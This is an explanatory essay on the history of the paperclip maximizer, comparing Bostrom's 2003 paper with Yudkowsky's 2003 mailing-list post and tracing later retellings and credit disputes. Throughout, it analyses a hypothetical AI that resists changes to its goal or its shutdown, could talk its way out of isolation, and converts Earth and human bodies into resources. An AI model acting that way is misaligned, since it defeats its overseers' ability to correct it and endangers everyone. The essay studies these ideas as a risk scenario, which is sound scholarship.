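# The Origin of the Paperclip Maximizer: Bostrom's 2003 Paper and the Dispute over Credit

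## What Bostrom wrote in 2003

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it would use first the Earth and then space to make them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a six-page conference paper. He reused it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and many readers think it originated there. People still dispute who thought of it first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, says that as far as he knows, he did, and he used paperclips as an example on a mailing list in March 2003.

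Bostrom belonged to Oxford University's philosophy faculty when the paper came out. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote on the Extropians list, an email discussion list on future technology. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, dates the list to 1991 and counts Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the people who later developed its ideas in public. (The username belongs to the researcher Luke Muehlhauser.)

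Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good at only one thing, nor does a corporation, because its parts are too loosely joined to make a single intellect. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means. Bostrom used the term "final goal" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012); in 2003 he wrote "top goal" or "supergoal".

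A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. Bostrom did not use the term in his 2003 paper, but it is the shortest way to state his example exactly. The maximizer's utility function scores every possible future only by the number of paperclips in it, so a future with people and a future without them rank equally if they contain the same number of paperclips.

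### The argument, in order

Bostrom warns at the start that he has room only for a "cartoonish sketch". In section 2 he lists ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. For instance, it might be the last invention people need to make and might follow human-level AI within days. Another difference is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, which he illustrates with two examples. He writes that humans rarely make willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have service to humanity as its supergoal and feel no urge to revolt. It could also have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it "would resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal".

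At this point in the paper, Bostrom has not yet described anything going wrong. He presents the paperclip machine, alongside the willing servant, as an example of a possible mind, to counter the assumption that a clever machine would have the same goals as clever people. A silly goal suits this purpose because no human has it. He asserts that such a mind is possible but does not develop the claim. Nine years later, he developed it and named it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

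Bostrom is more optimistic in Section 3. If ethics has answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence would reach them better than people do. Designers might not even have to specify its goal fully, since they could ask it to work out the real intention behind a clumsy request. This ability would not by itself solve the paperclip problem. The maximizer would understand that its makers never wanted the Earth turned into paperclip factories, but it has no goal that makes their intentions count, so this understanding would not change its conduct.

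The outcome therefore depends on the goal the machine starts with, which Bostrom discusses in section 4. He argues that an agent with top goal X, when considering whether to turn itself into an agent that wants Y, can judge the option only by its present goal, X. An agent that wants Y will do less for X, so the agent will normally decline. Bostrom uses this argument to reassure readers. He says that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you was never a friend, and that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will likewise not deliberately stop being so.

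The same reasoning applies to paperclips. Suppose the maximizer expects to make a trillion paperclips if it stays as it is, and a thousand if it rewrites itself to want staples. It judges both futures by the number of paperclips, so it refuses the rewrite. It gives no weight to the staples it would make or to the fact that everyone else finds its goal absurd.

Bostrom's qualifier "generally" is necessary because the agent's refusal to change its goal depends on the change resulting in fewer paperclips. If a stronger rival credibly offered two trillion paperclips in exchange for a change of goal, the same arithmetic would favor accepting. Bostrom also claims only that the agent will not change its goal *deliberately*, which leaves out accidental changes caused by faults when a system copies or rewrites itself.

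Section 4 also differs from section 2 because it concerns what an agent does to itself, whereas the machine in section 2 resists other people. But a rewrite by the programmers would reduce the number of paperclips by as much as a rewrite by the machine, so the machine has the same reason to prevent either. Whether it could stop the programmers depends on its power. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might well be able to thwart any opposition, and might even talk its way out of an isolated computer. He cites Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiment for the last point.

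Bostrom himself states the argument's most important limit. It holds for an agent with a definite goal structure and "a clearly identified top goal". People have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so the reasoning "need not apply" to them. Yudkowsky had suggested in an earlier message that superintelligences would probably have no goal systems. Bostrom (1999) replied on the Extropians list that intelligent behavior means smart, purposeful action. That seems right, but section 4 requires a single top goal, and people act purposefully all the time without one. The 2003 paper therefore shows how a machine designed with such a goal would behave, but not that superintelligences will be designed that way.

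Bostrom recommends the design anyway, arguing that it would keep a friendly machine friendly. He does not weigh the drawback that it would also keep a paperclip machine making paperclips. Yudkowsky (2001) had been more cautious on this point in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design proposal that Bostrom cites on friendliness. He noted that an AI that is absolutely certain of its supergoals has a motive to resist anyone who tries to change them. To leave room for correction, he proposed supergoals that the AI could regard as possibly wrong or incomplete.

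Bostrom returns to paperclips in section 5, where he considers how designers might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. They might build it to serve only themselves, or they might mean well but "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and produce a machine whose top goal is making paperclips. It then starts "transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Section 2 had used such a machine as an example of a possible mind, but here it is the result of an accident, and its resistance to having its goal changed would prevent anyone from correcting the mistake. Bostrom adds a subtler failure, a false utopia that looks desirable now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

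Some details familiar from later retellings are missing from the 2003 paper. The AI does not work for a paperclip factory, and the only factories in the story are the ones it builds. Nobody orders it to make paperclips, and Bostrom does not say what the programmers were trying to build when they made their mistake. The factory version is from his 2014 book. The AI also does not use human bodies for their atoms. Bostrom does write in section 4 that a superintelligence could kill off all other agents, but he is discussing superintelligence in general, and in the paperclip passages he leaves readers to infer what happens to humanity.

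Bostrom concludes that the way to minimize overall risk is "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible". He reasons that superintelligence will probably arrive sooner or later, so people will have to take the risk at some point. Advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things to molecular specifications, is a separate danger in war or terrorism. A superintelligence that came first could help with that danger, but if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both.

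The case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is *n* + (1 − *n*)*s*, which is larger. If *s* is 30 percent and *n* is 10 percent, the totals are 30 and 37 percent. (These figures are only illustrative; Bostrom gives none.) But if the extra years let designers reduce *s* to 10 percent, the second total falls to 19 percent and waiting is safer. Developing superintelligence "with great care" therefore conflicts with developing it "as soon as possible", and Bostrom does not say how much delay the care is worth.

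### Earlier versions without paperclips

The idea behind section 2 dates back at least to December 1998, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list about whether a superintelligence would be moral. Yudkowsky held that if something really is the moral thing to do, superintelligent beings would be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied, "I am not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral." He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being should be able to recognize good and bad, but he considered whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge a separate question. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival.

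Yudkowsky (1998), quoting this on December 6, called it "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted an AI that would seek out correct answers, because nobody could foresee where a fixed set of values would lead. If designers told a machine to value human survival but defined "human" too rigidly, he argued, it might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change themselves or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out how people meant their moral system to apply. The designers' job was to give it a strong desire to live by that system, with safeguards such as a clause letting humans overrule its other laws by democratic decision. He conceded, in coarser language, that people might be finished if the designers got it wrong. On December 8 Bostrom put the point more briefly to another subscriber, John Clark, writing,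 "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police."

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had each described part of the later paperclip example. Bostrom had written about the gap between intelligence and moral motivation, and Yudkowsky about the disaster that follows when a machine faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. Yudkowsky soon changed his view on the first point, and by June 2001 he was describing objective morality as "probably nonexistent" and telling readers of his past work that his design no longer depended on it.

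Stories of obedient machines gone wrong are much older than the list. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes in the timeline, robots ordered to serve men and guard them from harm meddle in every part of life and lobotomize people who resist. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, gave an example closer to the paperclip maximizer. He suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

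Yudkowsky enlarged the scale to the solar system and named it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe". In his version, the AI converts all the matter there into computing material and exterminates humanity in the process. He recalled first hearing the case from Minsky in slightly different words, but gave no date. He thought it could happen in two ways. The AI might fail to look far enough ahead to notice the harm, which he thought unlikely in a machine clever enough to rebuild a solar system. Or the programmers might make the proof a supergoal, though for them it was a subgoal. They wanted someone to be around to hear the answer, and they did not want it enough to kill six billion people. An AI given only the proof as its supergoal would lack that context. Yudkowsky thought this mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", although he also found subtler forms of the proposal common among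 people worried about controlling AI.

Bostrom (2002) tells nearly the same story in *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways in which humanity might end or permanently lose its potential, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence". The designers mistakenly raise a subgoal to a supergoal. They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom refers the reader to version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's document for further analysis. Both men had thus written before 2003 about a superintelligence that consumes the solar system to pursue a badly chosen goal, and Bostrom had acknowledged a debt to Yudkowsky, as Yudkowsky had to Minsky.

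The change to paperclips still strengthened the example. A proof can be finished, and Yudkowsky himself observed that once an AI has met a goal that no later event can undo, its continued existence serves no further purpose. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible never reaches that point, because there is always more matter to convert. Paperclips are also made directly from matter, whereas the mathematical example requires the extra explanation that matter is useful for calculation. And while a proof is a respectable thing to want, the goal of making paperclips is so plainly worthless that nobody could think it justified the outcome.

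### Publication and reprints

The paper first appeared in 2003, on pages 12–17 of volume 2 of the conference proceedings *Cognitive, Emotive and Ethical Aspects of Decision Making in Humans and in Artificial Intelligence*. Iva Smit and others edited the volume for the International Institute of Advanced Studies in Systems Research and Cybernetics. Most people now read the copy on Bostrom's website, which he describes in a headnote as "slightly revised", so its wording may differ from the printed version. A PDF on PhilPapers lacks the headnote and gives older web addresses in its references. Both paperclip passages are identical in the two copies, which makes a later change to them less likely, though only the printed volume could rule one out.

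A journal from Addleton Academic Publishers reprinted the paper in 2006, and the publisher's page for it has a shortened abstract. Susan Schneider then included the paper in her 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (Wiley-Blackwell, pp. 277–284). The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led at Oxford, listed the 2009 reprint correctly in one place. In another, it dated the paper 2003 but gave the title and page numbers of Schneider's 2009 anthology.

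## How the example came to be dated to 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* went on sale in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. By then people had been discussing paperclip maximizers online for years. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, lists related posts. Two by Yudkowsky date from August and September 2008, and the later one, "The True Prisoner's Dilemma", pits humans against an agent that cares only about paperclips. Other users posted "Extraterrestrial paperclip maximizers" in August 2010 and "Ethical dilemmas for paperclip maximizers" a year later, using titles that make sense only to readers who already know the term. The example had also spread beyond the forum by July 2011, when Carl Shulman reported there that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had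 cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario".

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also connected the example with Yudkowsky. In a blog post of May 25, *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, Aaronson (2012) answered a writer who had asked whether an AI without empathy would be a psychopath. He thought the word did not fit because it implies a deviation from human norms, which would never have applied to such a machine. He illustrated this with the paperclip maximizer, an example he said Yudkowsky "likes to use". The post is good evidence of whose name people attached to the example in 2012, but Aaronson did not say who had thought of it.

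In the comments, the mathematician Timothy Gowers objected that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could not exist. He asked what, other than a serious lack of intelligence, would stop it from wondering why it cared so much about paperclips. Aaronson suggested imagining that each paperclip gave the machine the equivalent of an orgasm, since most people, however clever, do not reason themselves out of wanting those. Gowers replied that this made the machine easy to understand in human terms, and Aaronson agreed.

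Bostrom gives a different answer in *The Superintelligent Will*, published in *Minds and Machines* that same month. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all of these skills and still lack whatever makes people question a pointless goal. This does not refute Gowers if he meant intelligence in some richer sense, but a machine would need only the narrower kind to be dangerous.

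Paperclips appear in that paper as one of three examples of a simple goal. An AI's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to "maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone" (the region of space and time it could ever affect). Bostrom adds that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. He gives no source for the paperclips, although he quotes Yudkowsky on another subject on the same page.

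The 2012 paper also states a step that the 2003 paper left readers to infer. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to acquire resources and remove threats, because both help it reach that goal. He applies this to making paperclips in his conclusion, and he notes in a footnote that human beings might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". So he had connected paperclips with the use of human bodies as material two years before the book, though not in 2003.

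### The factory version

The version most people now know is on page 123 of *Superintelligence*, in chapter 8. In it, an AI that manages production in a factory receives the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It then converts the Earth, and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe", into paperclips.

Bostrom's 2003 paper does not place the AI in a workplace, and the AI gets its goal through a design mistake. In the 2014 book, someone gives the AI a goal that makes sense for a factory. The mistake is asking for as many paperclips as possible and leaving out everything else people care about. Yudkowsky later objected to this version, but Bostrom has used it in interviews since.

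Bostrom also uses the example for a different purpose in the book. In 2003 he used it to show first that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, and then that designers could give it one by accident. Chapter 8 of the book is about failures so severe that humanity gets no second try. In an August 2014 discussion of the chapter for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, John Danaher explains that Bostrom puts the paperclip AI under "infrastructure profusion", the danger that an AI with an innocent-looking goal will turn much of the reachable universe into equipment for achieving it. The same part of the chapter includes the older Riemann hypothesis case.

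Bostrom next discusses an obvious remedy, asking for a limited number of paperclips. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them and is 99.9999 percent sure that it has succeeded, stopping has an expected utility of 0.999999. If counting again, with repairs where necessary, would halve the remaining chance of failure, it has an expected utility of 0.9999995, so the AI counts again. Bostrom argues that a sensible agent would never be completely certain, so it would always find another check worth making and might build enormous computers to help.

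He had made the same argument in a 2012 footnote about an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips. There he added an important condition, that the extra checking must not count against the agent's goal. If the goal also penalized using energy or matter, the tiny gain in certainty would at some point no longer justify more checking. Readers soon discussed limits of this kind. In *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book in late 2014, one participant proposed capping the AI's energy use. Another suggested telling it to make ten paperclips and then stop, without disturbing the world. If designers could make a machine understand the first half of that instruction, this person argued, they could make it understand the second. But "without disturbing the world" covers far more than "ten paperclips" and would be much easier for designers to get wrong.

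Danaher considered another limit, letting the AI stop once it was, say, 95 percent sure of success. Bostrom answered that nothing guarantees the AI would reach that level of certainty by a method people would find reasonable. Danaher was unsure whether such far-fetched possibilities would become likely with a sufficiently advanced AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also still uses the example to illustrate a possible mind, as he had earlier. An article on the book ten years after its publication (Quillette, 2024) mentions his three sample goals of counting Boracay's sand, making paperclips and enumerating pi, which he had used in 2012. Retellings mostly leave out this use and keep the disaster.

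### How the book's success moved the date

*Superintelligence* reached far more people than a conference paper could. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, that the book had become a *New York Times* best-seller. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about Bostrom and his institute, that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised *Superintelligence* publicly. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI.

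Journalists writing about the book used its most vivid example and seldom had a reason to mention where else it had appeared. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, published in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on September 11, 2014, Chen wrote that Bostrom had "created" the paperclip maximizer. In the next sentence she introduced his new book and gave its British and American release dates. Whether he created the example is disputed, and she did not say that he created it in 2014, but a reader who had never heard of the 2003 paper could easily suppose that the example was as new as the book.

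Her version also differs from both of Bostrom's. In the passage that CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, reproduced on its website, the machine starts by collecting paperclips and then realizes it could get more if it were smarter. It then buys them, steals them and perhaps turns all of the Earth into a paperclip factory.

The Register (2015), a technology news site, tied the example to the book even more closely that May. It used paperclips to explain "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's term for an AI that satisfies the wording of a goal in a way its makers never intended. Bostrom's own examples of this include an AI that is told to make people smile and paralyzes their faces, but he puts paperclips under a different term, "infrastructure profusion". The slip is small, since Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a form of perverse instantiation. But explaining the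 example in the book's vocabulary makes it seem to have originated in the book.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study that draws on science fiction to improve the behavior of robots, still cites the 2014 book for the paperclip maximizer. In one of its test scenarios, an AI improves the manufacture and distribution of paperclips before it considers converting the planet. This is recognizably the factory version, so the book is the right source for it. The citation is misleading only if a reader assumes the idea also dates from 2014.

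Writers on *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game in which the player is a paperclip-making AI, drew on different texts. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a November 2017 essay, traces the game to a thought experiment in *Superintelligence* and quotes the words about chunks of the observable universe. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* instead uses the 2003 passage, with its well-meaning programmers and its "top goal". The two texts can be quickly told apart by what the Earth becomes, which is "paperclip manufacturing facilities" in 2003 and paperclips in the book.

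### Wrong dates, added details and stray quotations

In a column that an investing blog reposted in July 2023, the economist Joshua Gans (2023) gave the wrong year for the example, writing that the notion of a paperclip apocalypse "arises from a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom (2014)". He knew the earlier text, because his own paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) credits the example to Bostrom (2003) and quotes the sentence about manufacturing facilities. That paper separately cites the 2014 book for the "control problem" of keeping a superintelligence from harming the people who build it. The column introduces the control problem immediately after the paperclips and gives 2014 as the only date for both. Gans probably merged the two citations when he shortened the argument for a general audience.

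Nobody has measured how common this mistake is. Gans's column makes it explicitly, but many similar-looking texts only cite the book, as *SciFi-Benchmark* does, or correctly say that the example appears in it.

Other writers go back to the 2003 paper but add details that Bostrom published later. Ough describes an AI "tasked with improving the output of a paperclip factory" and then quotes the 2003 paper's words about manufacturing facilities as Bostrom's account of what follows. The quotation is accurate, but the factory comes from the later book. By combining the two, Ough omits the programmers' mistake and makes the 2003 paper seem to be about an AI that carried a business instruction too far.

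TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World*, a May 2026 article from an organization that trains data professionals, dates the example to 2003 but adds two details to Bostrom's version. It says that the machine resists being shut down and eventually uses the atoms of human bodies. Bostrom's 2003 machine resists attempts to change its goal, not attempts to shut it down, and the paperclip passages do not mention atoms. Both additions follow reasonably from the goal, because a machine that is switched off makes no paperclips and human bodies are matter it could use.

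The same two details appear together in a well-known statement of the example, which begins "Suppose we have an AI whose only goal is". Bostrom said this in an August 2014 interview with HuffPost, then called The Huffington Post, a month after the book's British release. He said the AI would soon see that it would be better off without humans, since they might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. The quotation is short and complete, and it includes the human deaths that the 2003 passages leave out, so it is convenient for presenting the example in Bostrom's own words.

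The interview quotation is also easy to misdate. In February 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* introduced the paperclip maximizer as something Bostrom described in 2003. The article now has the quotation a few lines below its mention of the 2003 paper, so a hurried reader could think the quotation comes from that paper. This mistake is likely, but no clear case of anyone making it in a citation has come to light.

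The LessWrong page quotes Bostrom's 2003 phrase about "increasing portions of space" without naming him in the sentence. Two paragraphs earlier, it says that Yudkowsky was the first to mention the example, so readers could easily attribute the phrase to him.

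## Yudkowsky's claim and the evidence for it

In February 2018 the neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether the paperclip thought experiment came from Bostrom or whether Bostrom had taken it from somebody else. Yudkowsky replied, "As far as I know, it's me," then added, "It could still be Bostrom." He said that someone he had asked about it had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, Yudkowsky was the first to say "paperclips". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the exchange in the transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*.

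Yudkowsky's claim therefore rests at least as much on a search as on his memory. Searching one list can show who first used the word there, but Bostrom could have used it earlier in a draft, a talk or a conversation. Yudkowsky allows for this by including an "if" in his claim.

### A goal that nobody chose

Yudkowsky told Harris that the example began as a reply to someone who had asked what right people had to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. He sympathized strongly with the sentiment, and in 1998 he had argued against giving a superintelligence fixed values. But he thought the questioner was mistaken about what an arbitrary AI would do once it became far more powerful. He worried that the AI would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

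He restated this in a tweet that December, specifying that the paperclip-like structures give the most utility "per gram". This explains why they are tiny. An AI with a fixed amount of matter gets the most utility by making whatever scores highest for its weight. An office paperclip weighs about a gram. If, for illustration, a molecular one weighed a billionth of a billionth of a gram and counted for just as much, a gram of matter would yield a billion billion times as much utility in molecular form, and the AI would have no reason to make office paperclips. The structures resemble paperclips only by accident, and nobody need have mentioned paperclips to the AI.

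In the factory version from Bostrom's 2014 book, somebody does ask for paperclips. This is an outer alignment failure, in which the designers give the AI the wrong goal. Yudkowsky describes an inner alignment failure, in which the designers aim at one goal but the AI ends up with another. He called it an "utter alignment failure" in the 2018 tweet, and by October 2022 he was using the term "inner alignment".

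A laboratory might train an AI to do things people value by rewarding it whenever its work pleases them. Many internal goals could lead to pleasing work, and the training rewards only the work. The AI might therefore end up with a goal that matches the designers' in every situation it has met so far but favors something worthless once the AI is powerful enough to rearrange matter as it likes. The factory's owners could have avoided disaster by asking for something better, but the laboratory already did that and needs a way to make the AI adopt the goal it was given.

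Yudkowsky objected to the factory story on two grounds. He told Harris that the first general AI will come from a research lab dedicated to building one, just as the first airplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He also said the AI's builders will not be "dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He compared the story to a film plot, which needs somebody to be stupid to create a conflict. In his view, the real problem is that it is technically difficult to get an AI to have a particular set of goals, keep them and act on them. He meant paperclips to stand for anything worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies who accepts that things beyond human understanding might have great value.

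In a Twitter exchange in October 2022, Yudkowsky called the usual reading "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and its lesson "false and not valuable". "False" seems too strong. An AI that really had a badly worded goal would follow the wording rather than the intention, and the factory version depends only on that. Yudkowsky has a better case against the suggestion that wording is the main difficulty.

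LessWrong users disagreed about this in January 2023, when one of them asked what was wrong with the scenario. One defended the familiar version as a lesson in how precisely people would have to specify a goal. Another worried that readers might rightly conclude that nobody will build a paperclip maximizer, and then dismiss the risk from AI. In a separate discussion, a user blamed the misunderstanding on repetition of the paperclip example, and argued that if people had used several examples of a worthless goal, readers could have compared them and worked out what they had in common.

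In February 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 for his original message. He described it as the one where he first talked about losing control of an AI's utility function and the function's "most efficient fulfiller" being tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. He thought he had probably sent it to the Extropians list or to SL4, a mailing list he had founded. There is no public sign that anyone has found it, and no known statement by him from 2025 or 2026 addresses the example's origin.

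### The post of March 11, 2003

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on March 11, 2003, in a thread called "who cares if humanity is doomed". He was replying to someone who had apparently credited future AIs with several attractive qualities, and wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected hostile AIs to have any of them apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that people's sense that this is "stupid" relies on "our full moral architectures".

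Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky named a design, AIXI-tl, that he considered "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient". AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl is a version with limits on computing time and program length. Yudkowsky was therefore arguing that humanity's successor could be extremely capable and have no conscious experience.

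This closely fits the occasion he described to Harris. In both, somebody is relaxed about smarter minds replacing humanity, and Yudkowsky answers that those minds might care only about something worthless. In his remark about moral architectures, he also anticipates Gowers's 2012 objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that its goal was pointless. He argues that seeing it as pointless takes human values, which the machine lacks.

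The post's wording fits Yudkowsky's later account less well. "Manufacturing" paperclips suggests the ordinary wire kind, and the quoted lines contain nothing about molecules, a utility function or how the AI came by its goal. The lines fit an AI whose owner ordered paperclips as well as they fit an AI with a random goal, so they don't identify the failure as inner or outer. The post is good evidence that Yudkowsky used the paperclip example early, but the evidence for what he originally meant by it is his own recollection nearly fifteen years later.

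Yudkowsky may be remembering a different message. He probably wrote that message well after December 1998, because at that time he still thought that superintelligent beings would be bound by moral truth. It may even date from after June 2001, because he was then using Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example to illustrate this kind of disaster.

A LessWrong commenter who used the AI model Claude to research the question reported finding no earlier mention of paperclips in the archives of either list. SL4 opened in February 2000, and its archive holds 21,302 messages. The first message to discuss the paperclip maximizer dates from June 2004, when subscribers already treated it as familiar. However, the commenter did not list the search terms, and a search for "paperclip" would miss messages that spelled it "paper clip". The archives also would not include private emails.

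### When Bostrom's paper appeared

Most of the known dates for Bostrom's paper come from the same comment. He presented it at InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from July 28 to August 2. Claude took the conference dates from the Open Library catalog entry for the proceedings. The Wayback Machine's archived copy of Bostrom's homepage from July 29 does not list the paper, but its copy from August 5 does. The Wayback Machine first saved the paper on August 6. Its copies of the paper from August 2003, December 2003 and April 2004 are identical, so Bostrom did not add or reword the example online during those months.

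Other sources support part of this account. MIRI's transcript includes the remarks to Harris that the comment quotes, and several LessWrong users quote the March post with the same wording. The conference is also consistent with the publisher of the proceedings, an institute for systems research and cybernetics. Claude's report is the only source for the dates of the web copies and the result of the archive search.

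Yudkowsky's post appeared about four and a half months before the conference, so he could not have taken the example from the published paper. He could have seen a draft, but nobody has established when Bostrom wrote the paperclip passages. Academics usually submit conference papers months in advance, and the comment suggests that Bostrom wrote this one in the first half of 2003, or possibly in late 2002.

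The paper's references give one small clue to when Bostrom wrote it. He dates *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although Yudkowsky published it in 2001. If Bostrom entered the year he consulted the web page, he was still working on the paper in 2003, but he could have written about paperclips before or after March 11.

### Who could have taken it from whom

On LessWrong, Michael Dickens argued that the example is Bostrom's. Yudkowsky's post mentions paperclips without context, which Dickens thought might be because Yudkowsky was referring to Bostrom's paper. Dickens asked where the earlier source was if Yudkowsky was instead referring to one of his own. He thought Bostrom's passages read like an original source. He concluded that Yudkowsky's memory was probably wrong and that nobody had misinterpreted the example, but allowed that Bostrom might have misunderstood an earlier idea of Yudkowsky's,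 perhaps from a private conversation.

The dates weaken this argument, because subscribers in March could not have recognized a reference to a paper that appeared in the summer. The missing context is also weak evidence of an earlier source, since anyone can understand a machine that makes endless paperclips without having heard of it before, and Bostrom's first mention is only a short clause. Yudkowsky could still have taken the example from Bostrom, but only through a draft, talk or conversation before March 11, and no record of one has surfaced.

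It is easier to see how Bostrom could have taken the idea from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky sent the post to a list that Bostrom had written to, and Bostrom knew his work well enough to cite it twice in the paper. But there is no evidence that Bostrom read this thread, and if he had finished the passages by March 11, he would have had to take the idea from something earlier than the post.

The lack of a credit is also evidence that Bostrom did not borrow the example from Yudkowsky. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on the AI box and on friendliness, and in 2002 he referred readers to Yudkowsky for more on the mathematical version of the disaster, so he might have been expected to credit him for paperclips too. Still, those citations are to an experiment and a long design document. It is easy to pick up a phrase from a mailing list and forget its source, and few academics would think it needed a footnote. Bostrom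 also does not claim in the paper that the example is his own, and no statement by him about its origin has come to light.

An unrecorded conversation would explain both the casual tone of the post and the missing citation. The two men were certainly in touch around that time. Bostrom was the guest in an online chat for SL4 subscribers on September 18, 2003, but both texts were already public. The explanation's weakness is that almost no evidence could count against it. It also would not settle who deserves credit, because it doesn't show who in the conversation mentioned paperclips first.

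Bostrom and Yudkowsky could also have thought of the example independently. In its report, Claude found the evidence consistent with this, reasoning that Bostrom was illustrating an outer alignment failure and Yudkowsky an inner one. But the inner failure comes from Yudkowsky's statements since 2018 and does not appear in the lines he wrote in 2003. Bostrom's 2003 version is also not clearly an outer failure, because the programmers in it make a design mistake and nobody asks for paperclips. That is closer to Yudkowsky's worry about getting the intended goal into the machine than to the factory story.

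The 2003 texts are rather alike. Both men wrote of "manufacturing" paperclips to show that a very capable machine could have a goal people find absurd. Both had also recently used the mathematical example, Yudkowsky in 2001 and Bostrom in 2002, so each turned to paperclips within about two years. Since they followed each other's work, it seems more likely that the example passed between them than that they chose it independently, though the surviving texts do not show in which direction it passed. It could still be a coincidence, because paperclips are an obvious choice for a trivial product and the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office had already made them a joke among computer users.

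### How the wikis changed the credit

The credit on LessWrong's wiki changed more than once without decisive new evidence about who came first. An early version of the paperclip maximizer entry read "First described by Bostrom (2003)". An editor later replaced this with an unsourced claim that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had first discussed the idea in conversations around 2003. The next version credited Yudkowsky alone and placed the first mention on the Extropians list.

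The revision that introduced the conversations also replaced "paperclip maximizer" with "squiggle maximizer", a name meant to convey a goal that nobody chose. The AI's goal became "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". The editors added a historical note saying that many people had wrongly taken the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, when the intended lesson was inner alignment failure. They first presented this intention as fact, but later attributed it to Yudkowsky, writing that he "has since stated" it. The later wording is more accurate because the March post does not show that intention.

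By April 5, 2023, LessWrong's entry had its present wording, according to which Yudkowsky first mentioned "a squiggle maximizer" on the list. He had written about paperclips, and his message contains neither the new name nor the meaning that goes with it. Editors left the old wording in place elsewhere in the entry, where the squiggle maximizer still becomes more intelligent in order to accumulate paperclips.

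Some users objected that the renaming had erased a separate idea. One argued that an AI that makes literal paperclips because someone asked for them is not a squiggle maximizer, and that a shared origin is "just etymology" and does not decide what a term should mean now. Another complained that editors had retagged old posts about paperclip maximizers under a name their authors never used. A third thought the paperclip story was still good for beginners and had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were more likely than any other outcome. The point about utility per gram only partly answers this last objection, because it gives a reason to expect something very small but not any particular shape.

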